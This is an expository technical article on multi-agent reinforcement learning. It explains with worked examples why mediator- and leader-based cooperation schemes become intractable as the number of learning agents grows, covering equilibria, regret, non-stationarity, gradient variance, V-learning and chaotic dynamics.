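# Why mediator-based and asymmetry-based cooperation schemes become intractable as the number of learning agents grows

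## Cooperation among learning agents: games, equilibria and regret

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical payoff, and shifts towards the actions that have led to high payoffs. The agents often have separate interests, and each one's payoff depends on what all of them do. Game theory describes such situations. In some of them, agents that each act in their own interest reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

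Researchers have proposed many schemes to help learning agents cooperate. Some add a mediator, a third party that acts for the agents, advises them or pays them. Others give one agent a privileged position, for instance by letting it commit to a strategy before the rest choose theirs. Both kinds become harder to run as the number of agents grows, though what gets harder depends on the scheme.

Throughout, N is the number of agents and A is the number of actions available to each. An action profile assigns one action to each agent, and social welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs.

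### The public goods game

In the public goods game, each of N agents has one unit of money and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a number r between 1 and N, then split equally among all N agents, including those who kept their unit. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) defines an agent's payoff as its share of the pot, minus 1 if it contributed. With k contributors, each contributor therefore gets (r/N)k − 1 and every other agent gets (r/N)k.

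Take N = 3 and r = 2. The payoffs of any one agent are then:

| Contributors among the other two | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/3 |

Each contributed unit becomes two units, but the contributor gets back only 2/3 of a unit. Contributing therefore lowers an agent's payoff by 1/3, whatever the others do. The remaining 4/3 goes to the other two agents, so each contribution raises social welfare by 1. Each agent ends up with 1 if all three contribute and 0 if nobody does. The game is a social dilemma because each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

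When three learners play this game, each compares what its two actions earn, finds keeping better by 1/3 in every row, and contributes less often. Each agent's income then falls because the others are contributing less, and no agent can reverse this by its own choice.

Ivanov and colleagues saw this happen when they trained independent agents on the game. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reward without a mediator was 0.012 with three agents and 0.0 with ten and with 25. They had deliberately chosen games whose answer they already knew, so the results confirm the arithmetic more than they test it. People stop cooperating more slowly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in these games, summarises laboratory experiments in which human cooperation starts fairly high and then declines over repeated rounds. It also reports that reasoning language models become free-riders,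 agents that take their share without contributing.

The private loss from contributing is 1 − r/N. If r stays at 2 while the group grows, that loss rises from 0.33 with three agents to 0.80 with ten and 0.93 with thirty, so growth weakens the incentive to contribute even before any computational difficulty arises. The multiplier r matters just as much. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested groups of three language-model agents at r = 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, a range over which the private loss falls from about 0.63 to 0.03.

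When the same agents meet repeatedly, however, they can make their actions depend on earlier ones, and cooperation can then be in each agent's own interest. Learning agents don't necessarily find such arrangements. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-agent counterpart of the public goods game. Agents trained only against another learning agent ended up in mutual defection, although the infinitely repeated game has cooperative equilibria.

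### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Agents may choose their actions at random, but each must randomize independently of the others. The public goods game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes.

A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Imagine a mediator that draws a whole action profile from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying the action recommended to it. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, write this as one inequality for every agent i and every pair of its actions x and y:

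$$\sum_{z} \sigma(x,z)\,[\,u_i(y,z)-u_i(x,z)\,] \le 0$$

Here z ranges over the other agents' possible joint actions, σ(x, z) is the probability that the mediator draws the profile (x, z), and $u_i$ is agent i's payoff. The condition means that when the mediator recommends x, agent i cannot raise its average payoff by switching to y.

In the game of chicken, a mediator can raise social welfare by correlating the drivers' actions, without changing the payoffs or forcing anyone to act. Two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go straight, they get nothing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) considers a mediator that recommends that both swerve with probability 1/2, and that only one go straight with probability 1/4 for each driver. A driver told to go straight knows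 that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Swerving and going straight then both give 14/3 on average, so this driver has no reason to disobey either. Social welfare is 10.5, compared with 9.33 in the game's best Nash equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker still. An agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before it sees its recommendation, and its only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that the mediator picks one of the three moves at random and recommends it to both players. They always tie and earn 0. Committing in advance to any one move also earns 0 on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the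 other was told the same and can win with paper.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the public goods game, all three concepts give the same single equilibrium, in which no agent contributes. This is because, under any recommendation scheme, an agent that switches to always keeping its unit gains 1 − r/N for every contribution it would otherwise have made. Recommendations alone therefore cannot sustain contributions here, although they can improve outcomes in chicken. A third party that wants contributions has to change the agents' payoffs or make some of their choices for them.

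### Regret, and what learners reach

Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned by always playing its best single action in hindsight. If the agent played $x^t$ in round t while the others played $z^t$, its regret after T rounds is

$$R_i(T)=\max_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,[\,u_i(y,z^t)-u_i(x^t,z^t)\,]$$

Here are four rounds of the public goods game with N = 3 and r = 2, seen by one agent:

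| Round | Others contributing | Agent's action | Earned | Keeping would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | contribute | 1 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1 | contribute | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | keep | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | keep | 0 | 0 |

The agent earned 2. It would have earned 8/3 by always keeping and 4/3 by always contributing, so the best single action in hindsight is to keep. The regret is 8/3 − 2 = 2/3, or 1/6 per round.

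A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret tends to zero whatever the others do. One simple rule that achieves this is multiplicative weights (also known as Hedge), which keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and gives exponentially more probability to actions with higher totals. With A actions, its total regret after T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T log A, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

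The group's average play over T rounds is the probability distribution that puts weight 1/T on the action profile from each round. An agent's average regret is what it could gain by committing to the best fixed action against that distribution. If every agent's average regret tends to zero, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A small total regret is not enough because, as *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) points out, the negative regrets of some agents can offset another's large regret. Swap regret is a stronger measure that also counts what an agent could gain by rules such as "whenever I was about to play rock, play paper instead". When every agent's average swap regret tends to zero, average play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria.

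None of this guarantees a good outcome. In the three-agent public goods game, an agent's regret is 1/3 times the number of rounds in which it contributed, so the share of rounds in which no-regret learners contribute must shrink to zero. If all three agents always contribute, each earns 1 per round but its regret keeps growing, whereas if none ever contributes, they earn nothing and have no regret. This is because the calculation holds the others' actions fixed, so it ignores any cooperation that the agent's own behaviour might have sustained.

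Learning agents can also approach a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, even in large groups. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) proves that if all N agents use its learning rule, each has A actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then no agent's regret exceeds 96√N(2 + log A), however long play goes on. For three agents with two actions each, this guarantees that average play is within 0.01 of a coarse correlated equilibrium after roughly 45,000 rounds. For 300 agents it takes about 450,000 rounds, ten times as many for a group a hundred times larger. Two other algorithms from the same year have bounds that grow as N³ and N²¹, which are far worse but still polynomial.

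Under the theorem's assumptions, each agent receives, after every round, its exact expected payoff from every action against the others' current strategies. The stated running time excludes computing these payoffs, which may account for most of the computation in a large game without structure that simplifies it.

### Two families of remedy

A mediator in the full sense can act for agents as well as recommend actions. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues train, agents can delegate their choices to the mediator, which can penalize free-riding by making its contributions depend on how many have done so. A principal, a party outside the game that influences agents through payments or signals, can change the payoffs directly. With three agents and r = 2, a payment of more than 1/3 per contribution makes contributing the better action. In either case, the mediator or principal has to work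 out what the group should do and give each agent an incentive to do it.

The other family relies on an agent inside the game, either a leader or a shaper. A leader commits to a strategy first, and the others, its followers, respond to it. A shaper chooses its behaviour to influence how the others learn. "Asymmetry-based" is a working label for both, as researchers have no standard term that covers them. They use "Stackelberg games" for leaders and "opponent shaping" or "learning awareness" for shapers. Grouping the two has some mathematical support. Garrido-Merchán shows that a leader improving its strategy by gradient steps needs an extra term for how its strategy changes what the follower ends up learning, and that a well-known shaping method approximates this term by looking one learning step ahead. Weis and colleagues describe a similar split by speed, in which "naive learners" update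 often and "meta-learners" watch those updates and change slowly.

### What can become intractable

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, argue that a central coordinator's task "becomes intractable" in large populations. The coordinator must ask more agents for their preferences, account for interactions whose number grows exponentially, and start again whenever the agents' incentives change. They give this as a reason to use a decentralised method but do not prove the claim. They also group together several burdens that grow at quite different rates.

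The plainest is the size of the game itself. A full payoff table has one entry for every action profile, and there are A^N of them:

| Agents | Profiles with 2 actions each | Profiles with 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 95 trillion |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 9 × 10²⁰ |

Each entry in the payoff table holds N payoffs, so the table for thirty agents with two actions each contains about 32 billion numbers. Some games with large tables can still be described briefly. The public goods game for thirty agents has about a billion profiles, but the two numbers r and N describe it completely. A game whose payoffs can be described without listing every profile is called succinct, and Barman and Ligett note that most games of interest are succinct.

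Correlated equilibria are the solutions of a linear program, a standard type of problem that can be solved efficiently for its size. *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* (2013) gives that size as on the order of N·A² inequalities over A^N unknowns. For thirty agents with two actions, that means around a hundred inequalities and a billion unknowns. Solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the full payoff table but exponential in N, so any faster method has to exploit the short description that a succinct game provides. Sometimes such a method probably doesn't exist. Barman and Ligett proved that, in succinct games, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with more welfare than the worst one is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for a vast class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This result concerns worst cases, and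 particular games can be much easier. Some hardness results also don't depend on a large number of agents, since computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to need more than polynomial time even with two.

An algorithm also needs information about payoffs, and to get it may have to sample many rounds of play, query payoffs at profiles of its choosing, or have the agents exchange messages about payoffs that each knows privately. How much information it needs depends heavily on the equilibrium. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, observe that randomised regret-based learning finds an approximate correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in N, and prove that no efficient method exists without the randomness or without the approximation. For approximate Nash equilibria, Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that the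 number of queries is exponential in N even with randomness and only two actions per agent. The proof uses a slightly stricter notion of approximate equilibrium, in which agents put weight only on nearly best actions. Agents that learn without knowing one another's payoffs can also need exponentially many rounds to get close to a Nash equilibrium, according to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016).

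Payments can also grow with N, though sometimes only linearly. In the public goods game, a flat subsidy that covers each contributor's private loss costs N − r per round when everyone contributes. At r = 2, that is 1 unit for three agents and 28 for thirty, slightly less than the 30 units of welfare that full contribution by thirty agents creates. This linear growth is expensive but not intractable. From here on, "intractable" means either NP-hard or needing time, samples, queries, communication or payments that grow faster than any polynomial in N. The same scheme can be tractable in one of these senses and intractable in another, so it matters which is meant.

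Learning can also fail to converge, and more computation would not fix this. The guarantee for no-regret learners covers their average play, but their current strategies may never settle. This can happen even with two agents. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors, starting both players near the equilibrium, and after two thousand steps they had moved further away from it.

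## Why each agent's learning problem gets harder as others learn

When a reinforcement learner trains alone, its environment usually behaves the same way throughout training. When several agents learn together, each agent's environment includes the others, so it keeps changing as their behaviour changes.

### Old data mislead

Most results on this problem concern Markov games, in which the agents' actions also move a shared environment from one state to another. Each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. If agent i picks action x in state s while the others pick the joint action z, its reward is $r_i(s,x,z)$ and the environment moves to state s′ with probability $P(s'\mid s,x,z)$. An agent that ignores z sees only averages over it:

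$$\bar r_i(s,x)=\sum_z \pi_{-i}(z\mid s)\,r_i(s,x,z),\qquad \bar P_i(s'\mid s,x)=\sum_z \pi_{-i}(z\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,x,z)$$

Here $\pi_{-i}(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the others pick z under their current policies. The rules of the game, $r_i$ and P, stay fixed, but both averages change whenever another agent updates its policy. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Suppose that in the three-agent public goods game with r = 2, each of the other two agents contributes with probability 0.9 early in training and 0.1 later. Keeping is better than contributing by 1/3 throughout training. But contributing earns 0.87 on average in the early phase, and keeping earns 0.13 in the late phase, so an agent that happened to contribute early and keep late would wrongly conclude from its records that contributing earns much more.

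Q-learning is vulnerable to this error. It estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, and after every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. The proof that these estimates converge assumes that the two averages above don't change. Modern versions also store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, which stabilises learning for a single agent. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that with several learners, the buffer fills with transitions from policies the other agents no longer follow.

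An agent's learning problem gets harder the faster the other agents change their strategies. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) describes interactions between learners as non-stationary but typically slow to evolve. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee for multiplayer games that assumes the total movement of all the agents' strategies grows more slowly than the number of rounds, a condition no single agent can enforce.

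An agent that takes everyone's actions into account can avoid the problem, since $r_i(s,x,z)$ and $P(s'\mid s,x,z)$ don't depend on anyone's policy. Lowe and colleagues built their algorithm, MADDPG, on this fact. During training, each agent's critic, a neural network that estimates how good an action is, receives the actions of all agents. Each policy uses only what its own agent observes, so the agents can act separately after training. In a task where one agent had to direct another to a target, MADDPG agents reached it in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for the same method with critics that received only their own agent's action.

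The advantage was smaller in a navigation task, and it shrank as the group grew. With three agents, MADDPG cut collisions by 44% and the average distance from the targets by 5%. With six, the reductions were 14% and 0.1%. This is weak evidence about scaling because it comes from a single task with three training runs per setting.

### Noise from the other agents

Policy gradient methods usually learn from fresh data, so outdated data affects them less. They raise the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed it. But the reward also depends on what the other agents did, which looks like noise to any one agent.

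Suppose that all N agents receive a reward of 1 if every one of them picks action 1, and nothing otherwise. Agent i picks action 1 with probability $\theta_i$, currently 1/2. Write $a_i$ for its action, either 0 or 1, and R for the reward. One round of play then gives the gradient estimate

$$g_i = R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i}-\frac{1-a_i}{1-\theta_i}\right)$$

R is zero unless everyone picked 1, in which case the bracket equals 2. So the estimate is 2 with probability $2^{-N}$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean, $2^{1-N}$, equals the true gradient, but ten agents learn nothing from, on average, 1,023 of every 1,024 rounds.

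| Agents | Chance of a nonzero estimate | Mean divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00098 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 0.00003 |

It takes $2^N-1$ rounds for the average estimate to become as large as its standard error, so the number of samples needed becomes intractable as $N$ grows.

The example comes from Lowe and colleagues, but their proposition is wrong as printed. It rewards the agents whenever all their actions match, whether all 1 or all 0. At $\theta_i = 1/2$ the contributions of these two outcomes to the gradient cancel, so the true gradient is zero and no step can be in the right direction. The proof in the appendix instead uses a reward for "all 1", and for that game the chance of a step in the right direction is $2^{-N}$. In the abstract, Lowe and colleagues also attribute the difficulty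 to a variance that increases with the number of agents. In this example the variance falls, as they acknowledge in the appendix, and the difficulty arises because the mean falls faster.

The chance of a step in the right direction is a poor measure of how hard learning is. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward is a standard way to reduce noise. With ten agents, this raises the chance of a correct step from 0.1% to 38%, because the gradient estimate now points the right way for 387 of the 1,024 action profiles. But the estimate points the wrong way for another 385, the variance falls by only about 0.1%, and learning is hardly any easier.

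Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a much milder result. They compared an agent whose critic sees everyone's actions with one whose critic averages over what the others do. The first agent's gradient estimate has more variance, and the excess is at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where ε is the largest difference that one agent's choice of action can make compared with its average behaviour, B limits how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, and γ is the discount on future rewards. This bound is linear in N, and it doesn't conflict with the exponential example. It limits the variance, whereas in the example the mean vanishes. It also assumes that both critics are already exact. In the all-ones game, an agent with an exact averaging critic would suffer no noise from the others, but to learn that critic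 from play it would have to see the other N − 1 agents all pick 1, which happens once in 512 rounds with ten agents.

Kuba and colleagues also analysed COMA, an earlier algorithm whose baseline is the reward the agent would have received on average across its own possible actions, with the others' actions held fixed. Subtracting this baseline removes N from the bound, but in the all-ones game it only doubles the chance of a nonzero estimate, from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the others' actions, and Kuba and colleagues show that no baseline of this type can change it. They also found the best possible baseline for the rest of the variance. Adding it to multi-agent PPO, a method that limits how far each update can move a policy, cut the fluctuation in gradient size by two thirds on one StarCraft task.

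According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few people still use MADDPG, but its centralised critic is now widely used. The arithmetic of the all-ones game still applies to any method that relies on independent random choices to reach a joint success.

### The curse of multiagents

With N agents and A actions each, a tabular critic that takes everyone's actions as input needs A^N entries for every state. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this exponential growth the curse of multiagents. A neural network doesn't store each entry separately, but it must generalize correctly to action profiles it has never seen, and the theory below doesn't guarantee that it will.

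The growth carries over to the amount of data. The most direct way to find an equilibrium of an unknown Markov game is to try every action profile in every state many times, estimate the transition probabilities, and compute an equilibrium of the estimated game. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of samples that suffices, up to logarithmic factors, as

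$$\frac{S H^4 A^N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

S is the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the most any agent could gain by deviating. If the agents have different numbers of actions, the product of those numbers replaces A^N.

Better algorithms replace the product with the sum of the agents' action counts, or with the largest single count. With ten actions each, the difference is enormous:

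| Agents | Product | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 300 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least a constant times $SH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, multiplied by the largest action count of any agent. They conjecture that some algorithm can match this bound. The best one they describe, Q-FTRL, matches the bound's dependence on the episode length $H$, but its sample requirement grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. V-learning's requirement grows with only the largest count, but it needs more samples when episodes are long.

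### How V-learning avoids the product

V-learning never estimates the value of an action profile. Each agent stores, for every state and every step of the episode, one estimate of its own future reward, a count of visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. At first the estimates are as high as the rewards allow, which encourages exploration, and all actions are equally likely. All agents then run the same procedure independently:

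1. In state s at step h, the agent draws an action from its current policy and observes its own reward r and the next state s′. It needn't see what the others did.
2. It moves its estimate for s towards r plus its estimate for s′ plus a small bonus, which shrinks as visits accumulate. On visit number t the new observation gets weight (H + 1)/(H + t). With ten steps per episode, the hundredth visit gets weight 0.1, ten times what a plain average would give it, so the early and less accurate estimates fade.
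3. It reports the action and the resulting total to a small no-regret learner that handles only this state and step. That learner updates the agent's action probabilities.

The no-regret learner in step 3 is an adversarial bandit algorithm. It observes only the payoff of the action it took, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, including one that shifts because the other agents are learning. V-learning therefore does not need a stationary environment.

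After training, the agents act from their past policies rather than their final ones. They share one random seed, which selects an earlier visit to the current state at each step, and every agent draws its action from the policy it had at that visit. Because they all use the same visit, their actions are correlated much as they would be by a mediator's recommendations. Sharing the seed takes one message at the start, and each agent stores only its own past policies, so total memory grows linearly with N.

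Jin and colleagues prove that the result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Low regret leads to this equilibrium at each state and step, as in a one-shot game, and working backwards from the last step extends the result to whole policies. The remaining gain from deviating is at most ε after about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any agent has. All agents learn from the same episodes, so the bound doesn't sum their action counts. N appears only inside a logarithm, so going from ten agents to a thousand adds about 4.6 to one factor in the bound.

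V-learning doesn't need the full payoff information that Soleymani and Piliouras assume in *Cautious Optimism* (2025), but it converges more slowly. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the error of their method shrinks as N log T / T over T rounds of a game without states.

The guarantee doesn't cover social welfare. In the one-shot public goods game, V-learning quickly leads any number of agents to stop contributing. In games with many coarse correlated equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents reach, and selecting a good one can be NP-hard. The guarantee extends to Nash equilibria only in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. With more players or other payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a whole class of problems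 believed to be hard. V-learning can find correlated equilibria, but it needs A times as many episodes.

The bound can still grow exponentially with the number of agents, because it is linear in the number of states, S, and S counts configurations of the whole environment. If each of ten robots can stand in any of ten places, there are ten billion states. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) handles very large state spaces by assuming that a limited number d of features describes the game linearly. Its regret bound then grows with d and the largest action count instead of S. This assumption may not hold in every environment with many agents.

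That work belongs to a branch in which agents allow for errors in their model of the environment by judging each policy by its worst case over a range of transition probabilities. Earlier guarantees in this branch also required a number of samples that grew with the product of the agents' action counts. In *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) replaced the product with the largest action count. However, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes sixteen times as many samples, up to logarithmic factors.

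### When the others don't cooperate in learning

The V-learning theorem also assumes that every agent runs V-learning, which an agent cannot count on when it doesn't know the others. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies one learner that never sees its opponents' actions. Its theory covers two players, but the other N − 1 agents can be treated as a single opponent with a joint action. Earlier work had shown that in this setting, regret over K episodes of H steps each can be as large as the smaller of K and $\sqrt{2^H K}$, up to a constant. With thirty steps per episode, regret can therefore keep growing in proportion to K for about a billion episodes. This exponential comes from the length of the episode and exists even with a single opponent.

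Liu and colleagues get around it with a weaker benchmark, namely what the learner could have guaranteed itself against the worst of the policies that the opponents actually used. Their algorithm, a version of V-learning that restarts when it detects a change, has regret of order

$$\min\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. C measures how much the opponents' policies vary and L how often they switch. If the opponents never change, this is the ordinary $\sqrt K$. A group's joint policy switches whenever any member's does, so L can grow in proportion to N. When the others update after every episode, L is close to K and the second term is useless, but the first still keeps regret to about $K^{2/3}$.

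The weaker benchmark matters a good deal in social dilemmas such as the public goods game. After a single episode in which all the other agents keep their money, the benchmark drops to zero, and an agent can then meet it forever even if no one contributes again.

### Games whose payoffs drift

Payoffs can also change for reasons unrelated to learning, such as when road conditions alter drivers' best routes or a principal adjusts its payments. A fixed benchmark then stops making sense. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a two-player game whose payoffs change halfway through T rounds. Both players play the correct equilibrium in every round, yet their error is T/2 under a benchmark that adds up the payoffs from all rounds and then solves the combined game.

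An alternative is dynamic regret, which compares an agent's choice with the best action in each round. If every agent had low dynamic regret, each would be close to a best response in most rounds, and the group would be close to a Nash equilibrium. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) shows that outside zero-sum games, one can't guarantee every player a dynamic regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the game never changes.

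More modest goals are achievable. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides play into stretches where the game stays the same and measures regret within each. Learners that do well against such benchmarks can follow a moving set of coarse correlated equilibria if the number of changes grows more slowly than T. For two-player zero-sum games, *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives older rounds exponentially less weight, so the measure reflects how well the players track the current equilibrium.

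*A Black-Box Approach for Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers any number of agents that see only the payoffs of the actions they take. Let Δ be the total change in the game over T rounds. If the agents know Δ, they can learn an equilibrium, play it for a fixed time, and start learning again from scratch. For coarse correlated equilibria in games without states, the gaps between the agents' play and equilibrium then add up to about $(A\Delta)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. This total doesn't depend on N because the method's sample requirement comes from the learning algorithm it uses. But the average gap shrinks slowly. For a given Δ, making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many rounds. If Δ is unknown, the total grows as $\Delta^{1/5}T^{4/5}$, and the same improvement takes a hundred thousand times as many rounds.

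Without knowing Δ, the agents have to test whether their equilibrium still holds, and they lose more reward by testing than a single agent would. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both play a, a small amount D if both play b, and nothing otherwise, and they have settled on b. To check that the first agent shouldn't switch to a, they must try (a, b) about 1/D² times. Each trial counts as a loss of 1, since the second agent could have earned 1 by also playing a, so the total loss is about 1/D². A single agent testing an action that is worse by D also needs about 1/D² trials, but it loses only D each time, or about 1/D in total. For D = 0.01, the loss is about 10,000 with two agents and 100 with one.

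Testing whether an old equilibrium still holds also takes more samples as the group grows, because any of the N agents might have found a reason to deviate. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in a game without states, learning a coarse correlated equilibrium takes about A/ε² samples and testing one takes about NA/ε². With thirty agents, testing the old equilibrium therefore takes roughly thirty times as many samples as learning a new one.

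## When the joint learning process fails to settle

The strategies of a group of learners may settle at a fixed point, where further learning changes nothing. They may also cycle forever, or move chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to very different play later. Cycles and chaos are a problem for cooperation schemes because a mediator or leader that bases its decisions on the others' current behaviour needs that behaviour to last.

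### A learning rule that forgets

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied agents that keep a score, called an attraction, for each of their actions. If $u_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action a against the others' strategies in round t, the score $Q_t(a)$ and the probability $p_t(a)$ of playing a follow

$$Q_{t+1}(a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a)+u_t(a),\qquad p_t(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_t(b)}}$$

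The memory loss α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old score that fades each round. At α = 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago keeps about 35% of its original weight. The intensity of choice β controls how strongly the agent favours actions with high scores. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at very large β it almost always picks the action with the highest score. The rule is multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate when α = 0, and a noise-free version of experience-weighted attraction when α is positive. Experience-weighted attraction is a model from behavioural economics that describes fairly well how people learn simple games.

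In the public goods game this rule always settles, but on a bad outcome. Whatever the others do, keeping earns 1 − r/N more than contributing, so the gap between the two scores approaches (1 − r/N)/α. The probability of contributing then approaches $1/(1+e^{(\beta/\alpha)(1-r/N)})$, which is 3.4% for three agents with r = 2 and β/α = 10. Instability can arise only in games where an agent's best action depends on what the others do.

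### Random games with many agents

Sanders and colleagues studied typical games of that sort by drawing every payoff from a normal distribution with variance 1 and keeping the game fixed while the agents learned. Payoffs at different action profiles are independent, while any two agents' payoffs at the same profile have correlation Γ/(N − 1). Γ ranges from −1, where the agents' payoffs sum to zero, through 0, where they are uncorrelated, to N − 1, where all agents receive the same payoff.

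When the other N − 1 agents spread their choices over A actions each, an action's expected payoff averages about $A^{N-1}$ random numbers. The differences between an agent's actions therefore shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{A^{N-1}}$, and an agent with a fixed β would soon choose almost at random. Sanders and colleagues compensate by letting β grow at the same rate. Their results concern the scaled ratio

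$$g=\frac{\beta}{\alpha\sqrt{A^{N-1}}}$$

which they simply write as β/α.

For uncorrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, a short calculation shows when play can come to rest:

1. Suppose that it has. Multiply each agent's probabilities by A, so that they average 1, and let q be the average of their squares. If all actions are equally likely, q is 1, and it rises as agents concentrate on fewer actions.
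2. An action's expected payoff is a sum of many independent random numbers, so payoffs follow a normal distribution across actions. In scaled units its variance is $q^{N-1}$, because each of the other N − 1 agents contributes one factor of q.
3. At rest, the logarithm of an action's probability is g times its scaled payoff, plus a constant. These logarithms therefore have variance $g^2q^{N-1}$. For a quantity with mean 1 whose logarithm is normal, the average square is the exponential of that variance, so $q=\exp(g^2q^{N-1})$.

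Writing v for (N − 1) log q turns the last equation into $ve^{-v}=(N-1)g^2$. The left side is never larger than 1/e, so a solution exists only if

$$g\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{e(N-1)}}$$

Uneven strategies make payoffs more uneven, which in turn makes strategies more uneven. Each extra agent strengthens this feedback loop. Below the limit, one of the two solutions is stable, but above it the learning process never settles.

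| Agents | Limit on the scaled ratio g | The same limit on β/α, with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.20 | about 6,400 |
| 100 | 0.06 | about 2 × 10⁴⁸ |

The last column undoes the scaling. Larger groups are less stable if agents respond more sharply as the group grows, so that they can still tell good actions from bad. If α, β and the size of the payoffs all stay the same, adding agents makes the stability condition easier to meet, because each agent hardly reacts to payoffs that have averaged out. Sanders and colleagues conclude that complex behaviour is the norm in complicated games with many players, but this holds only for agents whose responses sharpen as the group grows.

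For competitive payoffs, with Γ between −1 and 0, the limit approaches the same value as N grows. On a map with 1/g along one axis and Γ from −1 to 0 along the other, the unstable region has an area of about $\sqrt{e(N-1)}$, which is 4.9 for ten agents and 16.4 for a hundred. One figure caption in the paper has the boundary moving the other way, but the formula and the main text both show the unstable region growing. Any amount of memory loss is enough for play to settle in a zero-sum game between two agents, but a small amount may not be enough with three or more.

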